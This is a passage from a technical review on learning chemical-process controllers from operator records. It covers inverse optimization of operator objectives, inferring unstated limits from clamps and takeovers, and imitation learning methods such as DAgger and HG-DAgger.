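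With κ = 3, none of the 15 start-ups failed. The median reward was 13,464, close to HOFLON's 13,393, and the worst run improved from 12,411 to 13,398. During the first 20 hours, the share of steps outside the range of the data fell from 35% to 7.5%.

Chan and colleagues also tried a Gaussian process with a different assumption about how smoothly the reward varies. Both versions predicted held-out historical runs almost equally well, but with smaller values of κ the second version often failed or ran outside the data. Accuracy on past records is therefore a weak test of how a controller will behave once it chooses its own actions. The study used one simulator with a fixed starting state and varied only the measurement noise, and the researchers chose κ = 3 using the same noise sequences for which they reported results. The study shows that the penalty is essential in this reactor, but not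 how the controller would handle a disturbance.

### A trial on a copper-mine thickener

A plant can also avoid much of the bias by collecting new data. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Partially Observed Industrial System Based on Offline Reinforcement Learning*, did this for a paste thickener, a tank in which solids settle out of a slurry and leave at the bottom as a thick underflow. They designed a PID controller to generate the training data, then used the data to train a learning controller that stays close to recorded actions and uses past readings to make up for what the sensors miss. On a working thickener at a copper mine, the learning controller reduced the tracking error of the underflow concentration by over 12%.

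The trial is better evidence than a simulation would be that offline learning can work on slow industrial equipment. It is weak evidence about learning from operators' records, because a known controller chose the actions from measurements that the learner could also use. Where a column has years of manual data, engineers could let a known controller run it for a few weeks, provided that the setpoints move enough to make the data informative. They could then compare the new data with the weighted estimates from the old records. A large difference would suggest that operators had been acting on information the historian did not record.

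## Inferring operators' objectives from setpoint changes

Repeated setpoint changes in the same direction suggest what the operator is trying to achieve, and a learning controller could adopt that as its own objective. Asking operators may not reveal this objective. Gupta and Zhang (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Decision-Making Models*, note that experienced chemical plant operators often have strategies that are poorly documented and hard to explain even to fellow operators. Inverse optimization and inverse reinforcement learning try to infer the objective from the operators' choices instead.

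### Inverse optimization

Ordinary optimization finds the best decision for a given objective and constraints. Inverse optimization starts with decisions and finds an objective, constraints or both that make those decisions optimal or nearly so (see the review *Inverse Optimization* by Chan, Mahmood and Zhu, 2021). To apply it to an operator, engineers typically assume that each choice nearly minimizes a weighted sum of known objective terms under known constraints, so that only the weights have to be inferred.

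Let xᵢ be the choice on occasion i, C(x) the list of cost terms for a choice x, and w the list of weights. The suboptimality loss is

lossᵢ(w) = w·C(xᵢ) − min w·C(x)

where the minimum is over all the choices that the constraints allowed at the time. If w were the operator's true weights, the loss would be the extra cost of the operator's choice compared with the best one available. The method finds the weights with the smallest total loss over all occasions. One weight has to be fixed in advance, or the weights have to add up to one, because otherwise setting them all to zero would give a perfect fit. *Data-driven Inverse Optimization with Imperfect Information* (2015) introduced this loss.

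Suppose a column normally takes 100 kmol/h of feed, and the operator can lower the feed setpoint to gain margin on product quality. The table gives invented figures for four settings. The weight on lost feed is fixed at 1, so w is the amount of feed, in kmol/h, that the operator would give up to avoid one off-spec minute per shift.

| Feed setpoint (kmol/h) | Feed given up (kmol/h) | Off-spec minutes per shift | Total cost |
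|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 12 | 12w |
| 95 | 5 | 5 | 5 + 5w |
| 90 | 10 | 2 | 10 + 2w |
| 85 | 15 | 1 | 15 + w |

The operator chooses 90. Going from 95 to 90 gives up 5 kmol/h to save three minutes, so w is at least 5 ÷ 3 ≈ 1.67. Going on to 85 would give up another 5 kmol/h to save one more minute, and the operator declines, so w is at most 5. Every value in between fits this choice perfectly, and seeing the same choice on the same feed a hundred times would not narrow the range.

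Now suppose the operator chose 90 in eight shifts and left the setpoint at 100 in two others. Leaving it at 100 is optimal only if w is 0.71 or less, so no weight explains all ten shifts. The total loss is smallest at w = 1.67, where 90 and 95 are equally good. A controller with this objective might well run the column at 95, which the operator never chose. Engineers who looked only at setpoint changes would miss this conflict, because their data would omit the two shifts without a change.

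*Inverse Optimization with Noisy Data* (2015) uses another loss, the distance between the observed choice and the predicted one. Gupta and Zhang cite a finding that losses based on how far a choice falls short of optimality can be statistically inconsistent, meaning that the estimate may not approach the true value as data accumulate. But the distance loss is much harder to minimize, especially when some decisions are yes-or-no, as in production planning.

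### The Dow study

In *Uncovering expert objectives in production planning via inverse optimization*, Dixit, Gupta and colleagues (2026) applied the suboptimality loss to production planning records from the Dow Chemical Company. These records show what planners intended rather than live setpoint changes, and the plant carried out only the first few periods of each plan before the planners revised it.

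The plant makes eight products on one unit, always in the same order. Planners decide how many batches to make in each campaign, an uninterrupted run of one product. They must stay within limits on stocks, campaign length, and the number and length of cycles, where a cycle is one round of all the products. The researchers interviewed a planner to draw up seven candidate cost terms, then inferred the weights from 70 past plans, each covering 200 time periods.

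Calculating the loss for a plan requires the alternative plan with the lowest objective value, and there are far too many alternatives to list. The researchers therefore started with trial weights, found for each historical plan an alternative with a lower objective value under those weights, and refitted the weights with these alternatives included. They repeated this up to 20 times. A small penalty on the size of the weights favored explanations with few terms.

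After fitting the model, they turned the weights into statements about how planners think and asked an expert planner whether each was true.

| Cost term | Inferred weight | Expert planner's view |
|---|---|---|
| Holding stock | Zero | Planners never explicitly calculate this cost |
| Too little stock at the start of a campaign | High | Matters more than the end, if either does |
| Too little stock at the end of a campaign | Higher than at the start | Planners can still influence it later |
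| Too much stock, at the start or the end (two terms) | Much lower than for too little | Running short is worse, because it can lose sales |
| Cycle length outside the desired range | Fairly high | Important as a hedge against uncertain demand |
| Gaps in production | Fairly high, but below both weights for too little stock | Planners almost never idle the plant on purpose |

To measure accuracy, the researchers fitted the model to 50 plans and used it to predict the other 20, and repeated this for five random splits. The seven-term model predicted stock levels better than a model without the last two terms. Both beat a model based only on the cost of holding stock, whose predictions were consistently much lower than the stocks planners kept. The random splits may make these results look somewhat too good, because planners revise their plans regularly and a test plan could be an update of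 one used for fitting.

The predictions were worse for later periods, so the researchers divided the horizon into four blocks of 50 periods and gave each its own weights. Over the horizon, the weight on low stock at the start of a campaign fell, while the weight on cycle length rose. The planner confirmed both trends. Early periods contain actual orders that the plant must fill, whereas later ones are based mostly on forecasts, and a steady cycle is one of the main protections against forecast errors. The new model also put more weight on low stock at the start of a campaign than at the end, as the planner had said it should.

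Fitting separate weights for each product improved accuracy again, but took almost 17 hours, compared with about 50 minutes for the seven-term model. The separate weights were also harder to interpret, because a high weight on low stock might mean that a product is important or that forecasts consistently underestimate demand for it.

The planner judged nine of eleven statements true. Some agreement was likely because a planner had helped choose the terms, so the two rejections are more informative. The planner rejected the ranking of the start and end of a campaign, which the time-dependent model corrected. The planner also rejected the statement that planners weigh production gaps against stock levels. The historical plans contained a few short gaps, which the model could not have predicted if it had put a very high weight on gaps. The researchers do not know what caused those gaps. If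 the cause was something outside the model, the inferred weight does not reflect the planners' actual preference.

The study is good evidence that inverse optimization can recover useful priorities from a few dozen industrial decisions when engineers know the constraints well. Live setpoint changes are harder to analyze because operators respond to a changing process, often within minutes and partly based on information that nobody records.

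### Inverse reinforcement learning

A column operator's next choice depends on how the column responded to the last one. Inverse reinforcement learning is designed for such sequences. It looks for a reward function that would explain the recorded states and actions. A common version, called maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, assumes that

P(sequence) ∝ P(the process responds this way) × exp(r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T)

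where r₁ to r_T are the rewards at each step. If the process is equally likely to produce two sequences and one earns a total reward 1 higher, it is e, or about 2.7, times as likely to appear in the records. The operator can therefore make mistakes, but costly ones are rare. Fitting the model means choosing the reward function that makes the actual records most probable.

The probabilities have to add up to one over all possible sequences, which is impractical to calculate for a continuous process. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning avoids the calculation by training two networks against each other. One is a learner that chooses actions. The other is a discriminator, which estimates the probability that a state and action came from the records and not from the learner:

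D(x, u) = exp(r(x, u)) ÷ [exp(r(x, u)) + π(u|x)]

Here π(u|x) is the learner's probability of taking action u in state x. Training alternates between adjusting r to make the discriminator more accurate and adjusting the learner to make its actions harder to distinguish from the recorded ones. The learner has to produce its own sequences, so in practice the method needs a simulator.

Plants run in different modes, with different feeds, setpoints or equipment conditions, so a single reward fitted to all modes may describe none of them well. In *Multi-Mode Process Control Using Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) added a third network that infers a mode variable z from each sequence and passes it to both the reward and the learner. They tested the method on two simulated processes, mixing the records from both modes without labels.

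| | Fed-batch bioreactor | Stirred tank reactor |
|---|---|---|
| The two modes | A model parameter of 0.5 or 0.7 | A setpoint change from 88 to 90°C or from 88 to 86°C |
| Actions | Light and inflow | Coolant valve |
| Source of the records | A reinforcement-learning controller | A reinforcement-learning controller, then a PI controller in a separate test |
| Amount of data | 2,112 runs of 20 samples | 2,112 runs per source; the PI runs had 300 samples, 10 seconds apart |
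| Result | Learned a different batch profile for each mode, with a reward slightly below the expert's | Adapted to both setpoints, with a small remaining error when it learned from the first source |

Lin and colleagues considered the PI controller the harder test because its output depends on the accumulated error. But neither source was a human operator, and both were far more consistent than a person would be. The reactor may also be an easy test of mode detection, because its recorded state included both the temperature and the distance from the setpoint, which together determine the setpoint. In principle, the mode variable could separate operators with different aims, but the method infers one value for a whole sequence, and an operator's priorities may change during a shift.

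### When several objectives fit

Even perfect records may not determine the objective. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, show that several reward functions often fit the data equally well, even with unlimited data. One reason is that the reward r can be replaced by

r + γΦ(x′) − Φ(x)

for any function Φ of the state, without changing which actions are best. Over a long run the added terms cancel, except for one that depends only on the starting state. If Φ rises with the bottom temperature, the new reward seems to favor heating the column, although the operator's behavior is exactly the same. An engineer who read it as a list of priorities would be misled.

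Lin and colleagues note that the adversarial method can recover the true reward, up to a constant, if that reward depends only on the state. This guarantee does not apply to their bioreactor, because its reward includes a penalty for changing the actions.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that ambiguity about the reward does not matter if all the plausible rewards lead to the same outcome in the intended use. On the ordinary feed in the earlier example, controllers with w = 2 and w = 4 would both choose 90. Suppose a feed that is harder to separate gives 20, 11, 5 and 3 off-spec minutes at the four settings. The controller with w = 2 would still choose 90, but the one with w = 4 would choose 85, because the dividing line between 85 and 90 is now at w = 2.5.

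The operator's own choice on the difficult feed would narrow the range. If the operator chose 85, w lies between 2.5 and 5. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) proves more generally that observing behaviour under the same reward but different dynamics or discount rates can determine that reward. A few days of unusual feed can therefore reveal more about the operator's objective than another year of ordinary operation.

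### Imperfect operators and differences between shifts

Inverse optimization tolerates operators' mistakes, but it still fits weights to them. Kitaoka (2026), in *Outperformance Inverse Optimization*, calls the result "compromise weights" and proposes finding weights whose best solution is at least as good as the operator's choice on every cost term. The loss designed for this did better than the ordinary one in 14 of 15 comparisons on synthetic and real data. It would help if an operator used more steam than necessary and also got worse purity. It would change nothing in the feed example, because every setting that reduces off-spec minutes also reduces feed.

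The list of cost terms may also be incomplete. According to ISA Interchange, the blog of the International Society of Automation, operators without online process metrics naturally choose setpoints that minimize perceived disruption, stress and extra work. If the list includes none of these, the method will attribute the choice to a term it does include, such as quality. Omitting a limit can also distort the inferred weights. In a simulated planning problem in *An inverse mixed-integer optimization framework for learning interpretable models of expert decision making* (Holani, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), leaving out a rule that the planner followed made all three inferred weights equal, although the planner was optimizing only one of the terms.

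Dixit and colleagues treated several planners as one decision-maker, which would be risky with operators. *Comparison of operator performance in a mineral processing plant* (Pietila and Haavisto, 2010) grouped data by the operator on duty and found statistically significant differences in most process variables. Pietila and Haavisto attribute these to different control strategies and skills. If the eight shifts at 90 in the feed example belonged to one crew and the two at 100 to another, the first crew's weight would lie between 1.67 and 5 and the second's would be at most 0.71. The joint estimate of 1.67 would be far too high for the second crew.

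Separate weights for each crew are not enough, because crews may behave differently without wanting different things. *Data-Driven Control Insights* (Cox, 2023), an article from the analytics company Seeq, describes a crew that kept one pressure controller in manual much more than other crews did. The loop always oscillated after an equipment procedure that took place only on that crew's shift. Someone looking only at the records might have concluded that the crew preferred manual control. Engineers should compare crews over periods with similar feed, production targets and scheduled work.

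A setpoint change can also compensate for a faulty instrument. Suppose the thermometer at the bottom of the column drifts until it reads 2 kelvin too high. The operator raises the setpoint from 355 to 357 K, which keeps the true temperature at 355 K. The historian records a hotter column, so the method infers that the operator has started to care more about purity. A controller that learned this preference would overheat the column once somebody repaired the thermometer. Laboratory samples can help expose the error, since the acetone content of the bottoms would stay the same despite the apparent rise in temperature. If the operator lowers the setpoint again right after a calibration, the original increase was probably compensation.

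### Interviews and held-out decisions

The first check is whether the inferred objective predicts decisions that engineers left out of the fitting. Neighboring decisions tend to be similar, so holding out whole weeks, and ideally a whole crew, is better than holding out decisions at random. The predictions also need a simple baseline for comparison. In the feed example, always predicting 90 would be right in eight shifts out of ten, and an objective that did no better would add nothing. The most useful test periods have unusual feeds or prices, because objectives that give the same predictions in ordinary operation give different ones in those periods.

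An inferred objective can predict setpoint changes well and still be wrong, because a drifting thermometer may also produce perfectly predictable changes. Interviews can help if engineers follow Dixit and colleagues and ask about statements that could turn out false. For example, they could ask whether the operator would give up another 5 kmol/h of feed to avoid two off-spec minutes per shift, since a statement like "Quality is important to you" is too vague. An operator who says yes has a w above 2.5. Engineers should ask each crew separately, before showing anyone the inferred weights.

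If the predictions are good but operators reject the explanation, the reason may be a missing limit, a faulty sensor or an outside cause, as it may have been with Dow's production gaps. Operators who accept the explanation when the predictions are poor may be describing the site's official priorities rather than their own practice.

Engineers can also ask operators to choose between two simulated responses. *Learning the MPC objective function from human preferences* (2025) describes a method that fits an objective to such comparisons and uses it directly in an MPC. Comparisons take up people's time, so *Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences* (2026) adds two strategies for choosing which pairs to show. An operator may choose differently when comparing simulations than during a difficult night shift. But engineers can start both simulations from the same conditions with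 accurate temperatures, so they cannot mistake the effect of a biased thermometer for an operator's preference.

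## Inferring unstated limits from clamps and takeovers

In Boder's account, the clamps that disabled the refinery optimizer were spread across separate controllers for the cracker's reactor, its regenerator, a debutanizer and several other distillation columns. They covered most of the manipulated variables and many of the controlled ones. Any of them could have reflected a constraint missing from the controller, but the narrowed ranges did not show which clamps the plant still needed.

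The effects of clamps multiply. In Boder's example of a column with two handles, the top temperature and the reboiler flow, operators who narrow each range to a tenth of its width leave the controller only a hundredth of its original operating window. One clamp can also lead to another. With the steam clamped, an MPC has to move the reflux more to hold both purities, and an operator who dislikes those moves may clamp the reflux too. The earliest clamp is therefore often the best clue to the original problem, even if later ones reduce effective utilization more.

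### What a clamp may mean

The table lists five common explanations for a clamp and the evidence that would support each one.

| Explanation | What the records would show | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Missing constraint | Several crews clamp the variable when some other reading, such as pressure drop, is high | Ask the operators which reading they watch |
| Faulty valve or sensor | The basic loop behaves badly even with the MPC off | Move the valve by hand and look at the maintenance records |
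| Wrong model | The MPC's predictions were off in the hours before the clamp, perhaps only at some feed rates | Compare predictions with measurements, then run a step test |
| Distrust | Clamps depend on who is on shift, and the predictions were good | Interview the crew and check who has had the training |
| Forgotten temporary measure | The clamp has outlasted several changes of crew and feed | Find the entry that explains it and ask whether the reason still applies |

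More than one explanation can be true, since a crew may distrust a controller because its model is wrong. AIChE's *For Robust, Maintainable Advanced Control, Keep It Simple* warns that clamps meant to prevent poor control action usually point to a design fault or to a poor or missing model, so retuning the controller may not be the right first step. Starting with the basic loops makes sense because a sticking valve affects every controller above it. According to AIChE's *Troubleshooting Process Control Problems*, some of the benefit that plants credit to advanced control often comes from fixing such loops during the project.

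Boder describes a case that is harder to classify, in which an MPC relieves a constraint with a combination of moves that the operators dislike. The moves may be right, in which case the operators need training, or the controller may not account for what the operators know about which moves to make first.

The most direct test is to restore the range for a few hours, with the operator's agreement and an engineer present. If the controller moves to the old limit and the pressure drop starts to climb, a constraint is probably missing. If nothing goes wrong, the clamp may have been unnecessary, although a few hours of normal operation cannot rule out a limit that matters only in an upset.

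### Learning a limit from the direction of corrections

If a constraint is missing, the next step is to estimate where it lies. The direction of an operator's correction is usually more reliable than its size. An operator who cuts the steam by 2 t/h almost certainly wanted less steam, but may have chosen 2 because it is a round number. *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that uses only the direction.

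Their MPC chooses the plan ξ, a series of future actions and states, that minimizes

J(ξ) − γ ln(−g(ξ))

Here J is the ordinary cost, −g is the margin to the unknown limit, and γ sets how much the margin matters. The second term rises steeply as the margin approaches zero. The method assumes that people correct the controller before it breaks the limit, and that on average their corrections reduce this total.

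Suppose the unknown limit is a maximum pressure drop L, somewhere between 30 and 70 mbar. The controller starts with the middle value, 50, and plans to run at 40 mbar. Cutting the steam by 1 t/h would lower the pressure drop by 4 mbar and cost 0.2 units of production. With γ = 0.5, a small cut is worthwhile only if

0.5 × 4 ÷ (L − 40) ≥ 0.2

which means that L is at most 50. If the operator cuts the steam, the controller therefore discards every candidate above 50. It also discards those at or below 40, because the operator is supposed to act before the limit is broken. The range is now 40–50 mbar, and the next guess is 45.

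A limit may also depend on several quantities at once. The method then represents g as a weighted sum of known features and searches for the weights. Each correction cuts away part of the space of possible weights, and the next guess is the center of the largest ellipsoid that fits into what remains. With r unknown weights, where r is at least 2, every correction removes at least 1/r of the volume. The number of corrections is therefore at most

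ln(V_end ÷ V_start) ÷ ln(1 − 1/r)

rounded up, where V_start is the initial volume and V_end is the volume of a small ball of weights that the person would accept. For a simulated pendulum with two unknown weights, this gives 16 corrections. (Xie and colleagues print 17.28, which leaves out a factor of π.) Over 50 runs the method needed about 12 on average. A comparison method that also used the size of each correction needed about 240.

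The method can also detect that no candidate fits. If the true weights lie outside the initial range, the guesses drift toward its edge, and a final guess very close to the edge counts as a failure. In a test with a range that was too narrow, the method stopped after seven corrections. On a column, such a failure would mean that engineers should widen the range or reconsider the features. The test did not cover a limit on a variable missing from the features. Such a limit might lead to contradictory corrections instead of a steady drift.

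Fifteen people tried the method in two simulated games, with ten trials each per game. They had to teach a drone to fly through a gate and a robot arm to reach through a slot, without the controller knowing where the openings were. In both games they succeeded in 89.3% of trials, with about 16 corrections per success. The same people then taught a real Franka robot arm to pour water into a sink as it moved past. They succeeded in 84% of trials, with about seven corrections per success.

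Failures came mainly from people giving corrections in the wrong direction. Such a correction can cut away the true limit, and no later correction brings it back. Xie and colleagues suggest loosening each cut slightly or screening out likely mistakes, but they did not test either idea. The drone learned only the top edge of the gate, because all its targets were higher than the gate and it never came near the bottom edge. Similarly, a column that has run at maximum throughput all year may reveal an upper limit on steam but no lower one.

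These people could see a robot respond almost immediately, but a column operator may cut the steam three times before the first cut has taken full effect, so those cuts should count as one correction. Some clamps don't show which direction the operator prefers. An operator who narrows a temperature range from 345–365 K to 354–356 K has ruled out moves both up and down, perhaps just to keep the controller still.

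### Why takeovers happen before the limit

Suppose the temperature in a vessel must stay at or below 95°C, and the operator needs three minutes to arrest a rise. If the temperature is rising by 1 degree a minute, the operator has to take over at 92°C. If it is rising by 2 degrees a minute, the operator has to take over at 89°C. Both takeovers protect the same limit:

takeover temperature + 3 × (rise per minute) = 95

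A learner that uses only temperature cannot explain these two takeovers. If it averages them and acts at 90.5°C, a temperature rising 2 degrees a minute will peak at 96.5°C. If, to be safe, it never exceeds 89°C, it loses several degrees that the operator would have used when the temperature was rising slowly.

In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) proved a general version of this for constraints learned from safe demonstrations. They distinguish the failure set, where the failure has already happened, from the backward reachable tube, which also includes every state from which failure is unavoidable. In the example, the vessel is in the tube when it is at 91°C and heating by 2 degrees a minute, although it is still four degrees below its limit.

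In the proof, an expert who always avoids failure never enters the tube, because failure is certain from there. An expert who avoids only the failure set therefore produces the same demonstrations as one who avoids the whole tube. The learner marks as unsafe any state that it would have visited but the expert never did. If the expert visits every state outside the tube at least occasionally, the learned constraint is the tube.

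Qadri and colleagues checked this with a simulated car that had to steer around a round obstacle. One version could turn and change speed about twice as sharply as the other. They trained a learner on about 200 safe demonstrations for each version and compared the regions it learned with tubes calculated from the equations of motion. The learned regions resembled the calculated ones, and the less agile car had the larger region, although the obstacle was the same. The errors occurred mainly where there were few demonstrations.

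In a plant, an inferred limit therefore depends on how quickly the operator and the equipment can respond. When the temperature is rising by 2 degrees a minute, a controller that can stop the rise in one minute could safely wait until 93°C. If a fouled heat exchanger lengthens the response to five minutes, taking over at the old point of 89°C is too late, and the temperature will reach 99°C.

An MPC already predicts future temperatures, so it needs the failure limit of 95°C, from which it can calculate its own margin. If engineers enter 89°C instead, the MPC adds a second margin to the operator's. When the temperature is rising by 2 degrees a minute, an MPC that also needs three minutes of lead time will start to act at 83°C. Qadri and colleagues describe the same excessive caution when a constraint learned on one system is applied to another.

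Engineers can often recover the failure limit if the takeovers happened at different rates of rise. Fitting

takeover temperature = L − t × (rise per minute)

to the two takeovers gives t = 3 minutes and L = 95°C. Real operators add some caution. If they allow an extra minute, the fit gives t = 4 and still finds the right limit. If they always keep one degree in hand, the fit gives L = 94°C, and only the operators can explain the difference. If they take over at 90°C regardless of the rate, they are probably responding to an alarm, and the fit has found the alarm setting.

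### How sure a learner can be

Most plants will have only a few relevant takeovers, so an inferred limit needs a measure of confidence. Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, show how to get one from a small number of stops. For a plant, the procedure would be:

1. Record the state of the process at each of N takeovers.
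2. For each takeover, calculate the distance to the most similar other one.
3. Sort these distances from smallest to largest and take number (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, where ε is the acceptable share of missed warnings.
4. Give a warning whenever the process comes within that distance of any recorded takeover.

With 25 takeovers and ε = 20%, the threshold is the 21st smallest distance. On average, the system will miss at most 20% of the situations in which the operator would have taken over, whatever the shape of the unsafe region. With N takeovers, the method cannot guarantee a miss rate below 1/(N + 1), so guaranteeing a rate of 5% requires at least 19 takeovers.

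In a simulation, a small drone hit obstacles in 52% of its flights. A warning system built from 25 of those crashes and data from safe flights prevented all collisions in 50 test flights, but it intervened often. The guarantee covers missed warnings but not false alarms, which become more common as ε gets smaller.

The guarantee also assumes that takeovers are independent and that future ones will arise in the same way, but plant takeovers tend to come in clusters. If 25 of them came from five upsets, the most similar takeover would usually be from the same upset, so the distances would be too small and the system would miss more than the guarantee allows. Keeping one takeover per upset solves this but leaves only five, which raises the lowest possible ε to 17%. An updated controller may also get into trouble in new places, so the engineers would have to start collecting takeovers again.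 Even when the guarantee holds, it is relative to the operators' judgment, and Feldman and colleagues note that the region reflects how cautious the person was.

*Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) lets the user choose a confidence level, such as 90%, and looks for a constraint that is at least as strict as the true one with that probability. With few demonstrations, the constraint has to be very strict, so the controller earns little reward. If the reward is below the user's target, more demonstrations are needed. At 70% confidence, the controllers broke the true constraint in less than 30% of runs on four of five simulated robots. Higher confidence reduced violations further but also reduced the reward. This method suits an engineer who has to decide what number to enter, while the warnings from Feldman and colleagues' method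 suit an operator who needs to know when to look.

If the data are too few, choosing carefully what to collect next helps. Qiu, Chiu and Chou (2025), in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, fit a Gaussian process to the unknown limit and request demonstrations expected to follow its boundary where the uncertainty is greatest. For a simulated drone, the method classified 99.2% of test points correctly as safe or unsafe, compared with 94.2% for randomly chosen demonstrations. On a plant, such a request would mean steering toward an uncertain limit, so operators should carry it out on a simulator.

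### Learning limits without unsafe data

A learner can also infer a limit without any takeovers or failures. In *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) assume that an expert would already have taken any better action that was allowed. They train a model of the process on safe demonstrations, make small random changes to the expert's actions, and use the model to predict the results. If a changed sequence would have done better than the expert's, it presumably breaks a constraint, and the learner treats it as an unsafe example. The learner also uses the mathematical conditions that an optimal plan must meet when it reaches a limit.

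In four simulated mazes, the overlap between the new method's inferred unsafe regions and the true ones averaged 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1. An earlier method, ICSDICE, scored 0.43, even though it also received data that could include violations. The new method's planned routes were still in unsafe regions 4% to 9% of the time. On five simulated robots, it led to 35% to 97% fewer violations than ICSDICE.

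Avoiding unsafe data is an advantage in a plant, where finding a column's flooding point by trial would mean flooding the column. But the method assumes that the reward is known and that the expert comes close to maximizing it. Suppose an operator keeps the feed at 90 kmol/h to reduce off-spec product, but the engineers have left quality out of the reward. The method would produce a false limit of 90 kmol/h, when the operator is expressing a preference of the kind discussed in the previous section. An operator who stays at 90 out of habit would cause the same error. The process model is another weak point, because routine plant data often vary too little to show what a different action would have done.

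### When an engineer should confirm a limit

A controller can use an inferred limit for warnings without much review, if the warnings are not so frequent that operators ignore them. An engineer should confirm the limit before the controller enforces it. Even a stricter limit needs this check, because too little steam can also harm the column, and several new limits together may leave the controller with no permissible action. Takeovers that suggest an existing equipment limit is too strict are a reason to review the design calculations, but they are never enough to relax the limit.

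The engineer should look for a physical reason for the limit and test whether it predicts takeovers that were left out of the fitting, taking particular care if the limit is based on one crew's takeovers. Boder recommends that designers ask several shift operators how they run the unit in manual, which constraints they watch and how they relieve them. These conversations also provide the candidate variables that the inference methods need. If nobody can explain a limit that predicts takeovers well, it can stay in use as a warning while the engineer keeps looking for a physical reason.

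A confirmed limit should be rechecked after equipment changes. A new valve or a cleaned heat exchanger changes how quickly the process responds, which changes the point at which someone has to act. If engineers store the failure limit and the response time separately, they can update the response time without changing the failure limit.

An inferred limit should also never replace the production objective. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) gives the example of a craft that is supposed to land but can avoid interventions either by landing properly or by staying away from the ground. A column controller could similarly respect every inferred limit by running at half its normal feed.

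### How temporary limits should expire

A simple default is for a clamp to expire at the end of the shift, but if the reason for the clamp is known, it is better to tie its expiry to an event. A clamp for a sticking valve should last until maintenance closes the repair order, and a clamp for an unusual feed should last until the feed changes. AIChE's advice on advanced control similarly suggests initializing operator limits according to the type of feed.

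Shortly before a clamp expires, the system should prompt the operator to confirm whether it is still needed, so that protection doesn't lapse unnoticed. If the stated reason for the clamp was a suspected hazard, it should stay in place until somebody answers. A clamp that operators have renewed three times is probably no longer temporary and should go to an engineer, who can repair the cause or add the missing constraint.

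The range should also widen gradually, because an MPC that has been pressing against a clamp may move as soon as the clamp loosens. For the temperature setpoint clamped at 354–356 K, the system could move each limit outward by 1 K every 15 minutes, about the time the loop takes to settle. The full range of 345–365 K would return after two and a quarter hours, and the operator could stop the process at any step. The temperature at which the operator stops it is useful evidence of where the unstated limit lies.

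## Learning from the operator's corrective actions

A takeover also shows which action the operator chose in place of the controller's. Suppose the column's controller proposes 10 t/h of steam and the operator holds the flow at 8 t/h. A learner could copy the 8, store the operator's action with its results and judge it by a reward, or assume that 8 was better than 10 and learn without a reward. Researchers have tested these approaches mainly on robots, cars and games, where corrections are frequent and take effect within seconds.

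### Why copying demonstrations fails

Behavior cloning trains a controller to predict the expert's action from the current state, using only examples from states the expert reached. Once the controller is running, its own actions determine which states come next, so a small error can lead to a state slightly different from those in the training data, where the controller is likely to make a larger error.

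Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) explain in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that if a clone picks the wrong action with probability ε in the expert's states, and no step can cost more than 1, its extra cost over T steps can grow as T²ε. Suppose a clone of a column operator averages one error per 10,000 one-minute steps. If it recovered from each error within a minute, it would spend an average of 0.07 minutes of a 12-hour shift in error. If it never recovered, the average would be 25 minutes, and doubling the period to 24 hours would almost quadruple it, to 99 minutes.

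More demonstrations of the same kind may not help. Ross and colleagues trained a controller to imitate a person steering a kart in a racing game, and extra laps of data did not improve it because the laps were very similar and contained few recoveries. In a second game, the expert always jumped well before an obstacle, so the controller imitating the expert often got stuck when it ended up right next to one. Similarly, an operator who never lets the column's pressure drop rise leaves no record of how to bring it down.

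For continuous actions such as valve positions, the errors can grow even faster. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that a smooth, deterministic clone's error can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in a process where disturbances die out by themselves. In their construction, the demonstrations fit two different processes, and the actions that stabilize one destabilize the other. When they simulated such a process, doing nothing eventually led to smaller errors than any of the clones they trained.

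This is a worst case that depends on the process dynamics being unknown, but it also applies to offline reinforcement learning that uses only the expert's data. Simchowitz and colleagues found that clones did better when they committed to a short sequence of actions at a time. They also proved that ordinary cloning works if the expert's data cover a wide enough range of states, which is another reason to want records from operators with different habits.

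### DAgger and its human-gated version

Ross and colleagues' remedy, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), collects the expert's actions in the states that the learner reaches:

1. Run the current controller and record the states it visits.
2. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those states.
3. Add the answers to all the earlier data.
4. Retrain the controller on everything and repeat.

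In the racing game, the kart stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds of about 1,000 data points each. In theory, the extra cost now grows roughly as uTε, where ε is the error rate in the learner's own states and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right after it. The guarantee is therefore weakest where mistakes are hardest to undo. On the column, u might be 15 for a steam move that the operator can correct in 15 minutes, but 240 for one that floods the column and takes four hours to correct.

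DAgger also needs an answer for every state, which is impractical in a control room. With one-minute data, the column's operator would have to give 720 answers per shift while running the plant. The answers would probably be poor, too. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, point out that people rely on feedback from the system they control, and that someone whose actions never take effect gets none. DAgger can instead switch control randomly between the person and the learner at every step, but a driver may experience this as a lag in the steering and start to overcorrect. On a column that takes 15 minutes to settle, an operator whose steam changes took effect only in randomly chosen minutes could hardly tell what any one change had done.

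In HG-DAgger, the "human-gated" version, the person decides when to take over and keeps full control until handing it back. The learner adds only the actions from these takeovers to its training data. This matches how operators already work and needs no extra labeling.

Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a car that had to weave between stationary cars on a two-lane road. Each controller started as a clone trained on 10,000 actions, and five further rounds of training each added at most 2,000 more. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than DAgger or cloning. On a real car with simulated obstacles, the clone left the road six times and collided once, DAgger left the road once and collided once, and HG-DAgger did neither. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that these counts are too small to prove much.

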